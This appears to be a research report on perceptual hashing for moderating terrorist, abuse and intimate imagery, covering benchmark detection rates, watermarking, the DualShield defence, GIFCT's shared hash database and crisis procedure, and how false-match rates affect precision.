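The image test used a registry of 98,985 product photographs from online shop listings. The search queries were altered copies of 2,000 of these photographs and altered pictures that were not in the registry. Half of the unregistered pictures were used to set each method's threshold, and the other half to check it. A copy counted as detected only if the right original ranked first and passed the threshold.

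The main threshold allowed one false match in ten million comparisons. Each upload goes through nearly 99,000 comparisons, so this works out at about one false match for every hundred unregistered pictures. At this threshold, the best method, a neural network trained specifically to find copies, detected 75.5 per cent of the altered copies. DINOv2, a general-purpose network, detected 65.0 per cent, and PDQ detected 49.5 per cent. The best copy-finding networks were trained on data restricted to non-commercial use, so a company can't simply put them into a product.

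The benchmark is better for comparing methods than for predicting how many copies would get past PDQ on a real platform. It gives every kind of alteration equal weight, whereas most of the attack videos that Squire found from the first days after each attack were direct copies. If, for example, 90 of 100 uploads are direct copies and ten are altered, a hash that finds all the direct copies and half the altered ones misses only 5 per cent of uploads.

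Researchers hashed the same 200 files on two computers with different processors. PDQ and pHash produced identical hashes on both, but one older algorithm produced different hashes for 89 per cent of the files. Two companies sharing hashes from that algorithm could fail to match even an unaltered copy of a file if their processors differ.

### Compression, framing and added material

Matching copies that have been compressed or changed in format is close to a solved problem. In the 2026 benchmark, nearly all methods, both classical and learned, recognised almost every copy that had only been recompressed, resized or adjusted in brightness.

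Changes in framing disrupt matching more because a classical hash records what is in each part of the picture. If someone crops an edge and the program stretches the rest to the standard size, the contents shift, and each part of the hash describes a different piece of the original picture. Neural networks can learn to ignore such shifts. In the 2023 test, NeuralHash was the least affected by the alterations overall, and the networks in the 2026 benchmark found many reframed copies that the classical hashes missed.

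An operator can also compute extra hashes for flipped and rotated versions of each picture. In the 2026 benchmark, these hashes raised PDQ's detection rate from 49.5 to 54.6 per cent. Dalins and colleagues had tried the same method in 2019 and found it less promising. They would have needed to roughly double the match threshold to recover most of the reframed copies, which would have slowed searches and produced more false matches.

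The effect of added material depends on its size. A short caption changes few bits of an image's fingerprint, while a large logo changes many. Every method in the 2026 benchmark did worst on pictures placed inside a larger image, such as a screenshot. A single fingerprint describes the whole image, so most of it then describes the picture's surroundings.

Additions can cause false matches too. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same border around unrelated photographs, the average distance between them fell from 0.49 to 0.33 for one hash. Many copies of the Christchurch video showed the same browser toolbar. A hash affected this way would tend to place unrelated recordings with that toolbar closer to the banned video.

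These are all ordinary edits, and alterations purpose-built to defeat a particular hash can get past classical and learned hashes alike.

### Why tolerance costs precision

A looser threshold reduces precision more for some hashes than for others. In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) plotted this trade-off for DinoHash, a 96-bit learned hash built on DINOv2. They altered a million AI-generated pictures in ways meant to resemble screenshots and reposts, then counted how many bits of each copy's hash matched the original's.

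They then moved the threshold step by step from 0 to 96 matching bits. Each setting gives a true positive rate (the share of altered copies that still match) and a false positive rate, which together form one point on a curve. Changing the threshold only moves the operator to another point on the same curve, so improving the curve requires a better hash. DinoHash had a better curve than both NeuralHash and Stable Signature, a watermarking method.

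The true positive rates in these curves were measured, but the false positive rates were too small to measure, so they were calculated. The calculation assumes that each bit of an unrelated picture's hash has an even chance of matching. The false positive rate at a threshold of τ is then the chance that at least τ of the 96 bits match, which is about one in two million for a threshold of 72 and about one in 1,400 for 64. With a million hashes in the database, a threshold of 72 would give about one false match for every two harmless uploads, while 64 would give about 700 for each upload.

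*MONET* reports groups of unrelated pictures whose 64-bit hashes differed by only one bit. One group contained a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each a small object on a plain background. If the bits behaved like independent coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would come that close only about once in 280 quadrillion pairs. *MONET* therefore added a second pass with a learned fingerprint, partly to recover from such errors and partly to catch copies the hash had missed.

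Kazempourradi and colleagues tested DinoHash using measured false matches instead of calculated ones. It ranked the right original first for 77 per cent of altered copies, against 58 per cent for PDQ. But at the strict threshold it detected only 23.7 per cent, less than half of PDQ's figure. This is probably because DinoHash also gave unrelated product photographs fairly similar hashes, so a threshold strict enough to keep them apart excluded most true copies. Product photographs on white backgrounds are a hard case, and DinoHash might do better on other material. Still, a false positive rate calculated from a formula is probably best read as a lower limit.

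*Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of medical scans, shows that a cautious threshold can miss many duplicates. It reports a manual check of 5,000 pairs of images that a search had picked out as possible duplicates. Of the pairs within the threshold, 99 per cent were duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the sampled pairs beyond it. Many of those were scans that somebody had cropped or adjusted before adding them to a collection. The share would be far smaller among all pairs of scans, because the search had already selected the closest candidates.

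The trade-off gets worse as a database grows, because each upload is compared with more images. To keep false matches to one in a hundred uploads with ten million images on file, an operator would need a false-match rate of about one in a billion per comparison. The 2026 benchmark was too small to measure a rate that low. It could measure one in 100 million, where the smaller version of DINOv2 detected 57.1 per cent of altered copies, down from 61.2 per cent at one in ten million. Two of the 64-bit hashes could not reach the stricter rate, because different images too often had identical hashes.

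The researchers' definition of a false match affected detection more than the choice of method did. Shops reuse designs, so the registry contained the same artwork on different phone cases and the same ring with different stones. The researchers removed such near-copies before the main test. When they left them in and treated them as different items, every method needed a much stricter threshold to distinguish them, so detection fell to 24 per cent or less.

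A moderator would often want a recoloured version of a banned picture to match, so some of these "false" matches would be correct in moderation. Moderators are more likely to have difficulty with lawful pictures that closely resemble banned ones, such as a news photograph taken at the same scene.

The researchers tried comparing small details in each upload with the stored original before accepting a match, but this did not improve detection. With false matches held to the same level, the system detected 60.9 per cent of altered copies with the check and 61.2 per cent without it. Most of the remaining false matches shared details with the original, so the check could not expose them.

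### What watermarks add

The benchmark also covered watermarks, which are invisible signals a publisher adds to a file before release. A detector can read the signal later without searching for a similar file. Kazempourradi and colleagues watermarked their test files, altered them, and counted how many copies they could still recognise by the watermark, by a fingerprint, or by at least one of them.

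| Material | Watermark | Fingerprint | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Sound | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | 92% | 64% | 92% |

The two methods fail on somewhat different images, so using both helps. But the video figure favors the watermark, because its detector was given the signal to look for and only had to confirm it, while the fingerprint system had to find the right clip in the whole registry.

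Watermark detection also produces false alarms. The built-in detector of one popular image watermark reported a valid signal in 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of images that had none, depending on the version. In the test, checking for the publisher's specific signal removed these errors. Adding a watermark also changes the image slightly. For one hash, this change pushed 62 per cent of images past the match threshold, although PDQ was almost unaffected. A service that uses both watermarks and perceptual hashes should therefore hash the watermarked copy.

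The main limitation of watermarking attack and abuse videos is that somebody has to add the watermark before the material spreads. Facebook could in principle have watermarked the Christchurch broadcast as it streamed, and copies might then have carried the watermark. A recording from the attacker's own camera would not have had it, and abuse videos that reach a platform from elsewhere would also lack it.

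### Strengthening a hash without retraining it

Developers can make a learned hash harder to defeat by training it on hostile alterations, as Singhi and colleagues did with DinoHash. But a retrained network gives pictures new hashes, so the operator has to rehash the whole database. This is a serious obstacle for companies that hold only the hashes of illegal pictures. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to protect an existing hash without changing it. Its system, DualShield, acts when a picture is published and again when somebody uploads a possible copy.

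Before a picture is published, DualShield changes it slightly, a step the paper calls hardening. A program looks for a change that makes ordinary variants match the picture more reliably while unrelated pictures still don't match. The hardened picture serves as the reference for later searches. It is also the only version the public sees, so anyone who wants to evade the hash has to start from it.

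DualShield compares each uploaded image with the reference many times instead of once. Each time, it adds fresh random noise to both images, runs the original hash and records whether they match. The majority result determines whether the upload counts as a match. An alteration designed to push a hash just over the threshold usually depends on exact pixel values, which the noise changes.

Sun and colleagues tested the DualShield defence on eight learned hashes and three collections of images. Simulated attackers who knew everything about the hash, the threshold and the defence succeeded on average 98.6 per cent of the time against the unprotected hashes and 11.8 per cent against DualShield. For attackers who couldn't see how the hash worked, the rate fell from 20.6 to 1.3 per cent. One of the eight hashes is useless for moderation because it matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the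 test, with or without the defence. Leaving it out raises the fully informed attackers' success rate against DualShield from 11.8 to 13.5 per cent.

Hardening raised the share of ordinary edited copies that went unrecognised from about 0.3 to 6 per cent, averaged over the eight hashes. For one hash the share rose from 0.5 to 23.6 per cent, mainly because of changes in framing. Hardening also visibly changed the texture of pictures protected for some hashes, although for others a viewer would hardly notice the changes.

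A bigger problem with banned material is that the platform can harden a picture only if it handles the picture before anyone else has a copy. That is plausible for a photographer's work but not for abuse imagery already in circulation, for which only the repeated comparisons remain. On their own, these reduced the success rate of fully informed attackers from 98.6 to 43.8 per cent, but that of other attackers only from 20.6 to 18.0 per cent. They also require noisy versions of the reference picture, which a company that has received only a hash can't make. Whoever holds the picture would have to compute and share many hashes for each item.

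DualShield also guarantees that no change to the upload smaller than a certified radius, R, can turn a match into a miss. The guarantee is statistical and holds at a confidence level the operator chooses. The radius is R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the strength of the random noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy comparisons that give a match, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. R is zero if the comparisons split evenly, about σ if 84 per cent match, and about 2σ if 97.7 per cent match.

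In the tests, the radius R averaged about 0.3. The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If black counts as 0 and white as 1, turning a single value from black to white is an alteration of size 1, more than three times the radius. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an alteration of size 0.3 would change each value by about a fifth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, which nobody could see.

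Cropping moves or removes much of the picture, so the change in pixel values is normally far larger than 0.3. Sun and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover such edits. The protected hashes often withstood attacks much larger than the certified radius, but those results hold only for the attacks tested. The certified radius is valuable against tiny, carefully calculated alterations, including ones nobody has invented yet, but it would not have helped with a phone recording of a television.

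### From still pictures to video

An edit usually affects a whole video, so having many frames may not make a video easier to recognise than a picture. If each of 300 frames had an independent 50 per cent chance of matching, at least one would almost certainly match. But a change of framing affects every frame, so all 300 may fail to match together. More frames also mean more chances of a false match, and operators can't tell from tests on still pictures how many matching frames to require.

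The video part of the 2026 benchmark is small. Kazempourradi and colleagues registered 120 clips of five seconds each, mixed them with 323 others, and applied 24 kinds of alteration. They set the thresholds to allow false matches for 1 per cent of unregistered clips, but on new clips the rate was between 3.2 and 6.8 per cent. They had set the thresholds using only 20 clips, many from the same few films. Given the uncertainty in these estimates, the true rate for some methods could be as high as 17 per cent.

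With that caveat, the methods detected between 44 and 65 per cent of the altered clips. A copy-finding network that averaged its description of each frame over the whole clip was the best at ranking the right original first. It did so 96 per cent of the time but detected only 54 per cent of the altered clips at the threshold, which had to be set higher because clips from the same film had similar averages. Attack footage could cause the same difficulty, since a banned extract and a lawful one may come from the same news broadcast.

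Most methods recognised the great majority of simulated screen recordings, which is encouraging because many copies of the Christchurch video were made that way. But a simulation applies the same distortion every time, while real phone recordings vary in shake, angle and reflections. The Australian test used real videos, many of them much longer than five seconds, but did not count false matches. Neither test therefore shows how often a system would mistake one full-length video for another in a large database.

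The results for sound are somewhat firmer because they come from a test with 1,000 registered recordings in an index of 6,350. The best method detected 86 per cent of altered recordings. On simulated re-recordings, one of the six methods ranked the right original first every time, another did so in 85 per cent of cases, and the other four did so in fewer than half. These results support Facebook's decision after Christchurch to add audio matching for filmed copies, though the benefit evidently depends a lot on which method a platform uses.

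## How did the industry pool its hashes and coordinate in a crisis?

When Facebook's moderators identify a new variant of an attack video, YouTube still has to find that variant itself unless Facebook shares the hash. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017, and its members share hashes through a common database. Since 2019 GIFCT has also run a procedure for the hours and days after an attack. Separate schemes share hashes of child abuse imagery and intimate pictures.

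### How a hash gets from one company to another

GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* describes the process in two stages. In the first, a member company finds content on its platform, such as a video, that it judges to be terrorist or violent extremist, and computes a hash of it. If the content fits GIFCT's categories for the database, the company adds the hash with a label giving the reason. It does not share the content itself or any information about the user who posted it.

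The second stage begins when somebody uploads a copy to another member's platform. That company's system hashes the upload and compares it with the shared hashes. If it finds a match, it flags the upload for human review. The reviewer confirms that the content is the same and then applies the company's own rules, so adding a hash to the database does not by itself remove anything from other members' platforms.

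Members have different rules, so the same match can lead to different outcomes. Ofcom found after the Buffalo attack that some platforms ban only organisations that states or international bodies have outlawed, while others ban a much wider range of groups and content. If a matching clip appears in a documentary, one company might leave it up with a warning and another might delete it. Members also decide how to match content against the database, so a company with a strict match threshold could miss a variant that another company catches using the same hash.

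Members can remove hashes from the database, for example after a review or when another member disagrees with an entry. They may also remove a hash because they no longer have the original. Every company limits how long it keeps content it has taken down, partly because of privacy law. Once it has deleted a video, it can no longer check whether the hash belongs in the database, or compute a new one if a better hash function comes along. The database can therefore lose an entry while copies of the video are still circulating.

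The shared database and crisis procedure are cheap to run. In 2025 GIFCT spent $215,588 directly on the two combined, out of total expenses of about $3.2 million. Its members pay for the expensive work of hashing every upload and having people review the matches.

### What may go into the database

At first, GIFCT members could add only images and videos from organisations on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Companies define terrorism differently, but they could all accept a UN list. The Christchurch attacker was not on it, so his video would not have qualified under the original rule. In 2019 GIFCT extended the rules to cover footage by attackers who stream or record their own violence. After a further review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda such as PDF magazines.

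A label can now refer to an organisation on the UN list, a type of behaviour or a particular attack. At the end of 2025 about 92 per cent of the hashes had a behaviour label and about 13 per cent had an attack label, so some must have had both. About three quarters of the behaviour labels were for glorifying terrorist acts, 16 per cent for graphic violence, 6 per cent for recruitment and instruction, and 2 per cent for imminent, credible threats. Most of the database is therefore probably ordinary propaganda, which Facebook had found easier to handle than the Christchurch video.

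### Hashes, items and variants

At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes representing about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and some 200 texts. That is nearly six hashes per item. One item can easily have several because copies that look the same to a viewer can still have slightly different hashes, and because companies use different hash functions. The total is therefore not a count of variants, and it is an even poorer measure of how many copies people have posted.

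GIFCT had given the same total of 408,000 distinct items a year earlier, but the breakdown was different: 330,000 images and 78,000 videos in 2024. This suggests the total wasn't simply left over from the earlier report, since about a thousand fewer images and a thousand more videos would leave it unchanged. Yet the number of hashes grew by about 123,500 in the same year, and GIFCT's account of the database doesn't explain why. Either most of the new hashes belonged to items already in the database, or members removed about as many items as they added, or some of both.

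The opposite had happened in 2024, when the number of hashes fell slightly as members cleared out old entries and the number of distinct items rose by 38,000. In both years, anyone using the database's growth to measure terrorist activity online would have concluded that such activity rose or fell depending on which number they picked.

The attack labels need the same caution. The largest, with 119,764 hashes, is for a killing in Udaipur, India, in June 2022, which the attackers filmed. Christchurch follows with 90,772, then Buffalo with 46,280 and an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with 32,258. The Udaipur video didn't necessarily have more variants or more viewers than the Christchurch video. Two months after Christchurch, Facebook's own database held just over 900 variants of that video, about a hundredth of the number of hashes now under the Christchurch label. Members have no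 doubt found more variants since, and still images count too, but these can hardly explain a hundredfold difference. Members may also have submitted sampled frames separately, which can add hundreds of hashes for a single clip.

For five attacks, the number of distinct items that GIFCT announced when the crisis procedure ended can be set beside the number of hashes at the end of 2025:

| Attack | Distinct items announced | Hashes at end of 2025 | Hashes per item |
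|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo, May 2022 | about 870 | 46,280 | 53 |
| Memphis, September 2022 | about 50 | 3,703 | 74 |
| Louisville, April 2023 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Perry, January 2024 | 2 | 41 | 21 |
| Moscow Oblast, December 2025 | about 6,681 | 6,652 | 1 |

The ratios are only rough because members could add hashes after the procedure ended, but the last row still stands out. GIFCT announced about 6,681 "visually distinct items" after a stabbing near Moscow, slightly more than the number of hashes its annual report lists for the same attack. Every item needs at least one hash, so unless members quickly removed some, GIFCT probably counted hashes and called them items. Nearly 7,000 new items in December would also have shown up in the year's total, unless members had removed a similar number. We therefore can't conclude from the announcement that the Moscow footage had eight times as many versions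 as the Buffalo footage.

The label figures show fairly clearly that new attacks account for little of the database's growth. Only two attacks in 2025 received labels, the one near Moscow and a stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland. Together they had 6,751 hashes at the end of the year, about 5 per cent of the year's increase. The percentages in the 2024 report also imply that the hash counts for Udaipur, Christchurch, Buffalo and Halle hardly changed during 2025.

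### The Christchurch Call and the crisis procedure

Two months after the Christchurch attack, the leaders of New Zealand and France brought governments and technology companies together in Paris to launch the Christchurch Call. Those who joined made voluntary commitments against terrorist content online, including to respond together and quickly after an attack. The Call has no hash database, and much of the practical work went to GIFCT, which began operating as an independent organisation in 2020.

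By then GIFCT had turned its members' improvised response to the Christchurch attack in March 2019 into a formal procedure, now called the Incident Response Framework. According to GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework*, the procedure started with a single type of activation, the Content Incident Protocol, which GIFCT first used after the Halle attack in October 2019. GIFCT later added two more types, one of them for attacks where there might be no footage to share.

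A review of the whole procedure followed in 2024. GIFCT says concerns about AI-generated content around attacks, and about attackers who radicalise themselves, informed the discussions. In September 2025 GIFCT (2025) replaced the old types with three new ones:

- A Perpetrator Content Incident is for attacks where the attacker has produced material, such as a live stream, that is directly related to the violence.
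- A Digital Footprint Incident is for attackers who had a significant online presence but produced no media as part of the attack.
- An Incident Advisory is for events where the facts are very unclear or where there is no obvious end point. GIFCT can change it to another type once more is known.

Members can add hashes of an attacker's material to the database only during and after a Perpetrator Content Incident. The response to the other two types of incident mainly helps moderators and investigators learn about the attacker, the accounts involved and the slogans or symbols to look for.

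A Perpetrator Content Incident begins only when GIFCT's Operating Board formally decides to start one. In 2026 the board consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, along with Discord and Twitch, which the other members had elected. Members are usually already exchanging news about the attack by the time the board decides. GIFCT then tells all members, the government of the country concerned and its own advisory committee, and members begin adding hashes while searching their own platforms. GIFCT ends the incident when enough time has passed since the violence and members report fewer attempts to upload new versions. Members can still add hashes after that, and GIFCT meets with companies, governments and civil society groups to review the response.

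After the San Diego attack, GIFCT started the procedure at 11:18 a.m. the next day and ended it shortly before 9 a.m. two days later. The late start may reflect when the recording surfaced, since the attackers had streamed the attack in a private call. Still, a procedure that starts on the second day would miss much of an upload wave like the one after Christchurch. Companies can remove copies from their own platforms without waiting for the board, though, and members were in touch about San Diego before the formal start.

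GIFCT used the procedure 14 times in 2025, out of 113 violent incidents that it and its members had alerted one another to. That brought the total since 2019 to 35. GIFCT has continued the list into 2026:

| Period | Activations | Of which members could share hashes of the attacker's material |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | 21 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 | 2 |
| 2026, to 10 November | 28 | 10 |

The early totals are slightly uncertain. GIFCT's report for 2024 lists seven activations that year, but the later list has only five, omitting Mumbai and Aleppo.

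In 2025, 12 of the 14 activations involved no hash sharing. The procedure began as a way to stop one video and is now largely a way to share information about attackers. Attack footage still leads to activations, though. There were ten hash-sharing activations in about the first ten months of 2026, almost as many as in the previous seven years combined, and six of them came between 14 September and 21 October. Attackers may be filming themselves more often, or the board may have become readier to act under the new rules, but we can't tell which from the list.

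Members added very few items after some of these incidents. GIFCT reported about six distinct items in a day and a half after an attack in Montreal in June, and about four in a day after one in Schongau, Germany, in July. As with the Perry shooting, the low numbers could mean either that few people tried to spread the footage or that members caught it early.

### Who is outside

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, and GIFCT (2026) put the number at 44 in November 2026. Far fewer use the database. The annual report lists 23 services that are connected to it or in the process of connecting, but these belong to about 19 companies, because the report lists Facebook, Instagram and Meta separately, as well as Google and YouTube, and Microsoft and LinkedIn.

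Seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025, including TikTok, Snap and the gaming platform Roblox. None of them was listed as a user of the hash database at the end of the year. They may well have good matching systems of their own, and as members they get warnings and briefings during a crisis. But a hash that YouTube adds to the database does not automatically protect TikTok, even though both are members.

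X left GIFCT in 2025, according to GIFCT because it wanted to focus on its internal safety work. It had been a founding member, as Twitter, and the 2024 report still listed it as a user of the database. Only members have access, so X can no longer check uploads against the shared hashes, and the other companies no longer receive hashes of variants that X finds first. This is a serious gap if the next attack video spreads as widely on X as the Christchurch video did. But membership alone guarantees little. The Indiana shooting video spread easily on both X and Facebook, whose parent company has been in GIFCT from the beginning.

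Small services are outside GIFCT for different reasons. To join, a company must publicly ban terrorist activity, let users report content and appeal decisions, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights. Since 2025 it must also pay dues. These are sensible conditions for access to a shared list of banned material, but they are hard for a file host with two employees to meet, and gore sites are very unlikely to apply. GIFCT now offers free help with the paperwork, and three companies published their first transparency reports in 2025 while working with its advisers.

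Ofcom concluded in 2022 that no single scheme could cover the whole internet, least of all one with limited membership, and that several approaches might have to run side by side. It gave the Christchurch Call, the EU Internet Forum and a platform run by Tech Against Terrorism as examples alongside GIFCT. Tech Against Terrorism alerts companies to terrorist content on their services, and a small company can act on an alert even if it has no matching system.

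File-sharing services are a particular weak point. *GIFCT Partners with UK Home Office on File Sharing Report* (Mellea and G., 2026) describes how extremists use them both to store material and to get around moderation elsewhere, by posting links on social platforms. Islamist groups often post the same item to several services, so removing one copy has little effect. Far-right extremists use these services less, except just after an attack, when they share the attacker's material. Extremists seemed to choose services for their familiarity and security features rather than for weak moderation. One of those features is end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from seeing a file and therefore from hashing it on its servers. Recruiting more file hosts to GIFCT would help with those that can inspect uploads, but much less with encrypted storage.

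### Abuse images, intimate images and incompatible video hashes

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, compiles its list of child abuse hashes centrally. Its analysts review reported images, decide whether they are illegal under British law, grade their severity and send the resulting hashes to member companies. GIFCT's members instead rely on the judgement of whichever company submitted the hash. The IWF's method is slower for each image because a trained person has to view it. Companies then have much less to argue about, since nobody claims that a child abuse image has news value, as they may for a propaganda clip.

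Intimate images need a different arrangement, because only the person shown may know that a picture was private. StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL has run since 2021, lets adults create the hash themselves. The person selects the picture on their own phone or computer, the software computes the hash there, and only the hash goes to StopNCII and on to participating companies such as Meta and TikTok. Because the picture never leaves the device, nobody at StopNCII can check what the hash represents. The companies have to check the uploaded picture themselves when it matches a hash.

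StopNCII also requires the victim to have a copy of the image or video. If a former partner secretly made a recording and kept the only file, the victim has nothing to hash until it appears online.

Video causes a further problem for all these schemes, because PhotoDNA for Video, vPDQ and TMK+PDQF produce quite different fingerprints. A program can't convert one into another, since each function discards most of the picture information that the others need. If three organisations each use a different function to hash 300 abuse videos, with no overlap, the shared list covers 900 videos, but a company that can read only one of the formats can find only 300 of them.

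The obvious remedy is to hash each video again in every format. For abuse material, only an organisation that may lawfully keep the video can do this. The Tech Coalition, an industry association against online child abuse, has been working on making video hashes interoperable in this way, so that companies using different systems can detect a video somebody has already identified. This is probably among the more useful improvements available, because it doesn't require finding new material or designing a better hash function. But somebody must have kept the original, so the deletion rules that apply to GIFCT's members would make this harder for much of the terrorist content in their database.

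### Sharing links, sounds and accounts

Hashes can match copies of a file, but they can't link a person's account on a gaming platform to the same person's account on a messaging app. In 2025 GIFCT convened investigators from its member companies, who described this as a growing difficulty. According to *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* (Gilmour, 2026), extremists split their activity among several platforms, for example by meeting a potential victim on one and moving them to another, so each company sees only part of it. The investigators also saw extremists become involved in child abuse and other crimes, which companies often assign to separate teams.

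Gilmour reports that the group wanted GIFCT to help members share information other than hashes, with safeguards and advice from human rights specialists. GIFCT has drafted a new confidentiality agreement to allow this. It also planned a working group for 2026 on sharing links, analysing sound and tracing how users move between platforms.

GIFCT had planned to share links even before the Buffalo attack, but members were still commenting on the design of an upcoming pilot in November 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025). The nature of links may explain part of the delay. A hash always describes the same file, but the page behind a link can change or disappear, and a shortened link hides where it leads. Investigators also need a safe way to open links, since some lead to malware. In August 2026, Mellea and G. still described identifying harmful links as an unsolved problem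 for the whole industry. They recommend that companies share file names and patterns of behaviour as well as links and hashes.

Members at the 2025 forum discussed a shared collection of terrorist audio. Companies could match uploads against it or use it to start training classifiers. It could include speeches, songs and the soundtracks of attacks, and so catch some of the video-game remakes. Whoever builds it will have to keep ordinary music out, or every company using it will get false matches like those from the songs in the Christchurch video.

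Child protection teams share information about accounts as well as hashes. Under the Tech Coalition's Lantern programme, which began in 2023, a company that finds an account breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation can share details such as a username, an email address or the keywords the person used. Other participants check their own services for a connection and each decide what to do, as GIFCT's members do with a hash. These details are far more personal than a hash, and a wrong report can cause trouble for an innocent person on every service they use, while a wrong hash may lead to a post being removed.

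## What does matching get wrong, and who can check it?

Hash matching can lead a platform to remove lawful material in two ways. An unrelated picture or video sometimes has a hash within the threshold, which produces a false match. The match can also be correct when the person posting the copy is reporting the news or documenting a crime. A more precise hash function prevents some false matches, but it can't protect lawful copies, because matching doesn't depend on who posts a video or why.

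### False matches and lawful copies

Ofcom's 2022 overview shows two unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a widely used research collection, that look nothing alike but have the same NeuralHash. A moderator who sees both pictures can spot the mistake immediately, but moderators often have only one of them. GIFCT's members share hashes without the content, and a picture hashed through StopNCII never leaves the victim's device. A moderator doesn't need the original to see that a holiday photo matched to an execution video is harmless. But when one intimate picture falsely matches another, the moderator would see a naked adult whether or not the match was correct.

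The best-known complaint about the removal of lawful copies comes from the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of human rights abuses in Syria. Footage that an armed group films as propaganda may also be evidence against it. The Syrian Archive reported that YouTube's automated tools had removed more than 100,000 of its videos, according to Just Security's *Scramble to Erase New Zealand Attack Videos Exposes Pitfalls Too*, published soon after the Christchurch attack. The figure shows that the problem can be large, but it isn't an error rate for matching, because it doesn't separate hash matching from classifiers or show how many videos YouTube later restored.

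Just Security objected to the shared database as well. At least 13 companies were using it at the time, and only they knew what was in it. The public had no figures for errors or appeals. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, the United Nations special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, had argued that Facebook's way of classifying groups as terrorist conflicted with international humanitarian law. Just Security also expected wrongful removals to affect mainly Muslims, because the companies had concentrated almost entirely on Islamic State and al-Qaeda.

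GIFCT says that people review the matches under each company's own rules and that users can appeal. These safeguards are useful but incomplete. YouTube suspended human review of flagged items after the Christchurch attack, when there were presumably more matches than ever. An appeal comes after the removal, which may be too late for a news report. Members must publish transparency reports, but they can meet this membership criterion by giving overall takedown numbers, without revealing how many of their hash matches were wrong.

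The complaint about one-sidedness is harder to judge now. Hashes labelled for Christchurch, Buffalo and Halle, all far-right attacks, made up about 7 per cent of the database at the end of 2025. Most of the rest have only a behaviour label, such as glorification of terrorist acts, which doesn't show what movement the material came from. The companies may have corrected the imbalance, but readers can't tell from the published figures.

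### How a small error rate produces many false flags

Suppose a platform receives one billion uploads, 5,000 of which are copies of banned items, and its matching system catches 80 per cent of those copies, or 4,000. If the system also flags one harmless upload in a million, there are 1,000 false flags, and 80 per cent of all flags are correct. If it flags one in 100,000, it still handles 99.999 per cent of harmless uploads correctly, but there are 10,000 false flags, and only 29 per cent of all flags are correct.

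The share of flags that are correct, or precision, is

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of uploads that are banned, r is the recall (the share of banned copies that the system catches) and f is the false-positive rate. In the example p is 0.000005 and r is 0.8, so r × p is 0.000004, or four in a million. Once f rises above that, most flags are false.

Now suppose the platform loosens its match threshold to catch more variants. Recall rises to 90 per cent, and the false-positive rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000:

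| Setting | Banned copies caught | Banned copies missed | False flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Loose threshold | 4,500 | 500 | 10,000 | 31% |

The platform finds 500 more banned copies and gets 9,000 more false flags, or 18 for each extra copy. Reviewing those false flags at a minute each takes 150 hours. A company might well accept that for child abuse videos if people check the flags before anything happens to the user. If the system blocks matches automatically, it blocks another 9,000 lawful posts.

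These rates are invented, and a false-flag rate of one in a million is hard to achieve when each upload has to be compared with a whole database. At the main threshold in the October 2026 benchmark, a billion uploads would produce about ten million false flags, although the benchmark's product photographs were an unusually hard case.

The calculation changes on the day of an attack. If the billion uploads included 1.5 million copies of one video, the number Facebook removed in the first day after Christchurch, the loose threshold would produce 1.35 million true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so more than 99 per cent of flags would be correct. This fits Just Security's view that suspending human review may have been appropriate after Christchurch but should not become normal practice. But about 10,000 harmless uploads would still be blocked. Precision also counts news reports containing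 the footage as true flags, and such reports are most common just after an attack.

A platform could reduce the harm by loosening the threshold only for the new video. If 1,000 of the million hashes in its database belong to that video, the looser setting applies to a thousandth of the database. The 9,000 extra false flags would then fall to about nine, assuming all hashes produce false matches equally often. In practice, a hash of a nearly blank frame produces far more than most, so the platform should remove such frames first. This still seems a much better way to catch variants than loosening the threshold for everything.

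### Who can look inside a hash database?

Even perfect matching leads to wrongful removals if the database contains a hash that doesn't belong there. Outsiders can hardly check for this, as Ofcom explained in 2022. A list of hashes doesn't show what the pictures were, and most people can't legally hold the originals of abuse imagery. A common precaution is to let many organisations search a database but only a few trusted ones edit it. The IWF's list comes close to this, but GIFCT's database doesn't.

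Publishing the hashes would create other problems. Ofcom says secrecy makes a matching system harder to evade, but public scrutiny could expose its errors and make people more willing to accept it. Publishing the hashes could also compromise privacy. GIFCT says nobody can turn a hash back into the original content. Ofcom is more cautious, because researchers have generated pictures from perceptual hashes, and some resembled the originals. Even a rough resemblance could be harmful if the database covers intimate pictures.

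GIFCT worked with an outside group, the American terrorism research centre START, on recommendations for making the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says the organisation would implement recommendations throughout 2025. The summary describes a review of the criteria for including content and gives no error rate. Reviewing the criteria is useful because vague criteria produce wrong entries, but it falls short of the independent audit that Just Security wanted. The public does know more than it did in 2019, because GIFCT's annual report now gives the share of hashes with each label and the reasons why members remove hashes.

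According to the same report, about 2 per cent of hashes had feedback from members at the end of 2025, and the vast majority of this feedback agreed with the labels and the decision to include the content. But members choose which hashes to comment on, and a company that disagrees with an entry can ignore it, so we can't use the feedback to estimate what share of the other 98 per cent is wrong.

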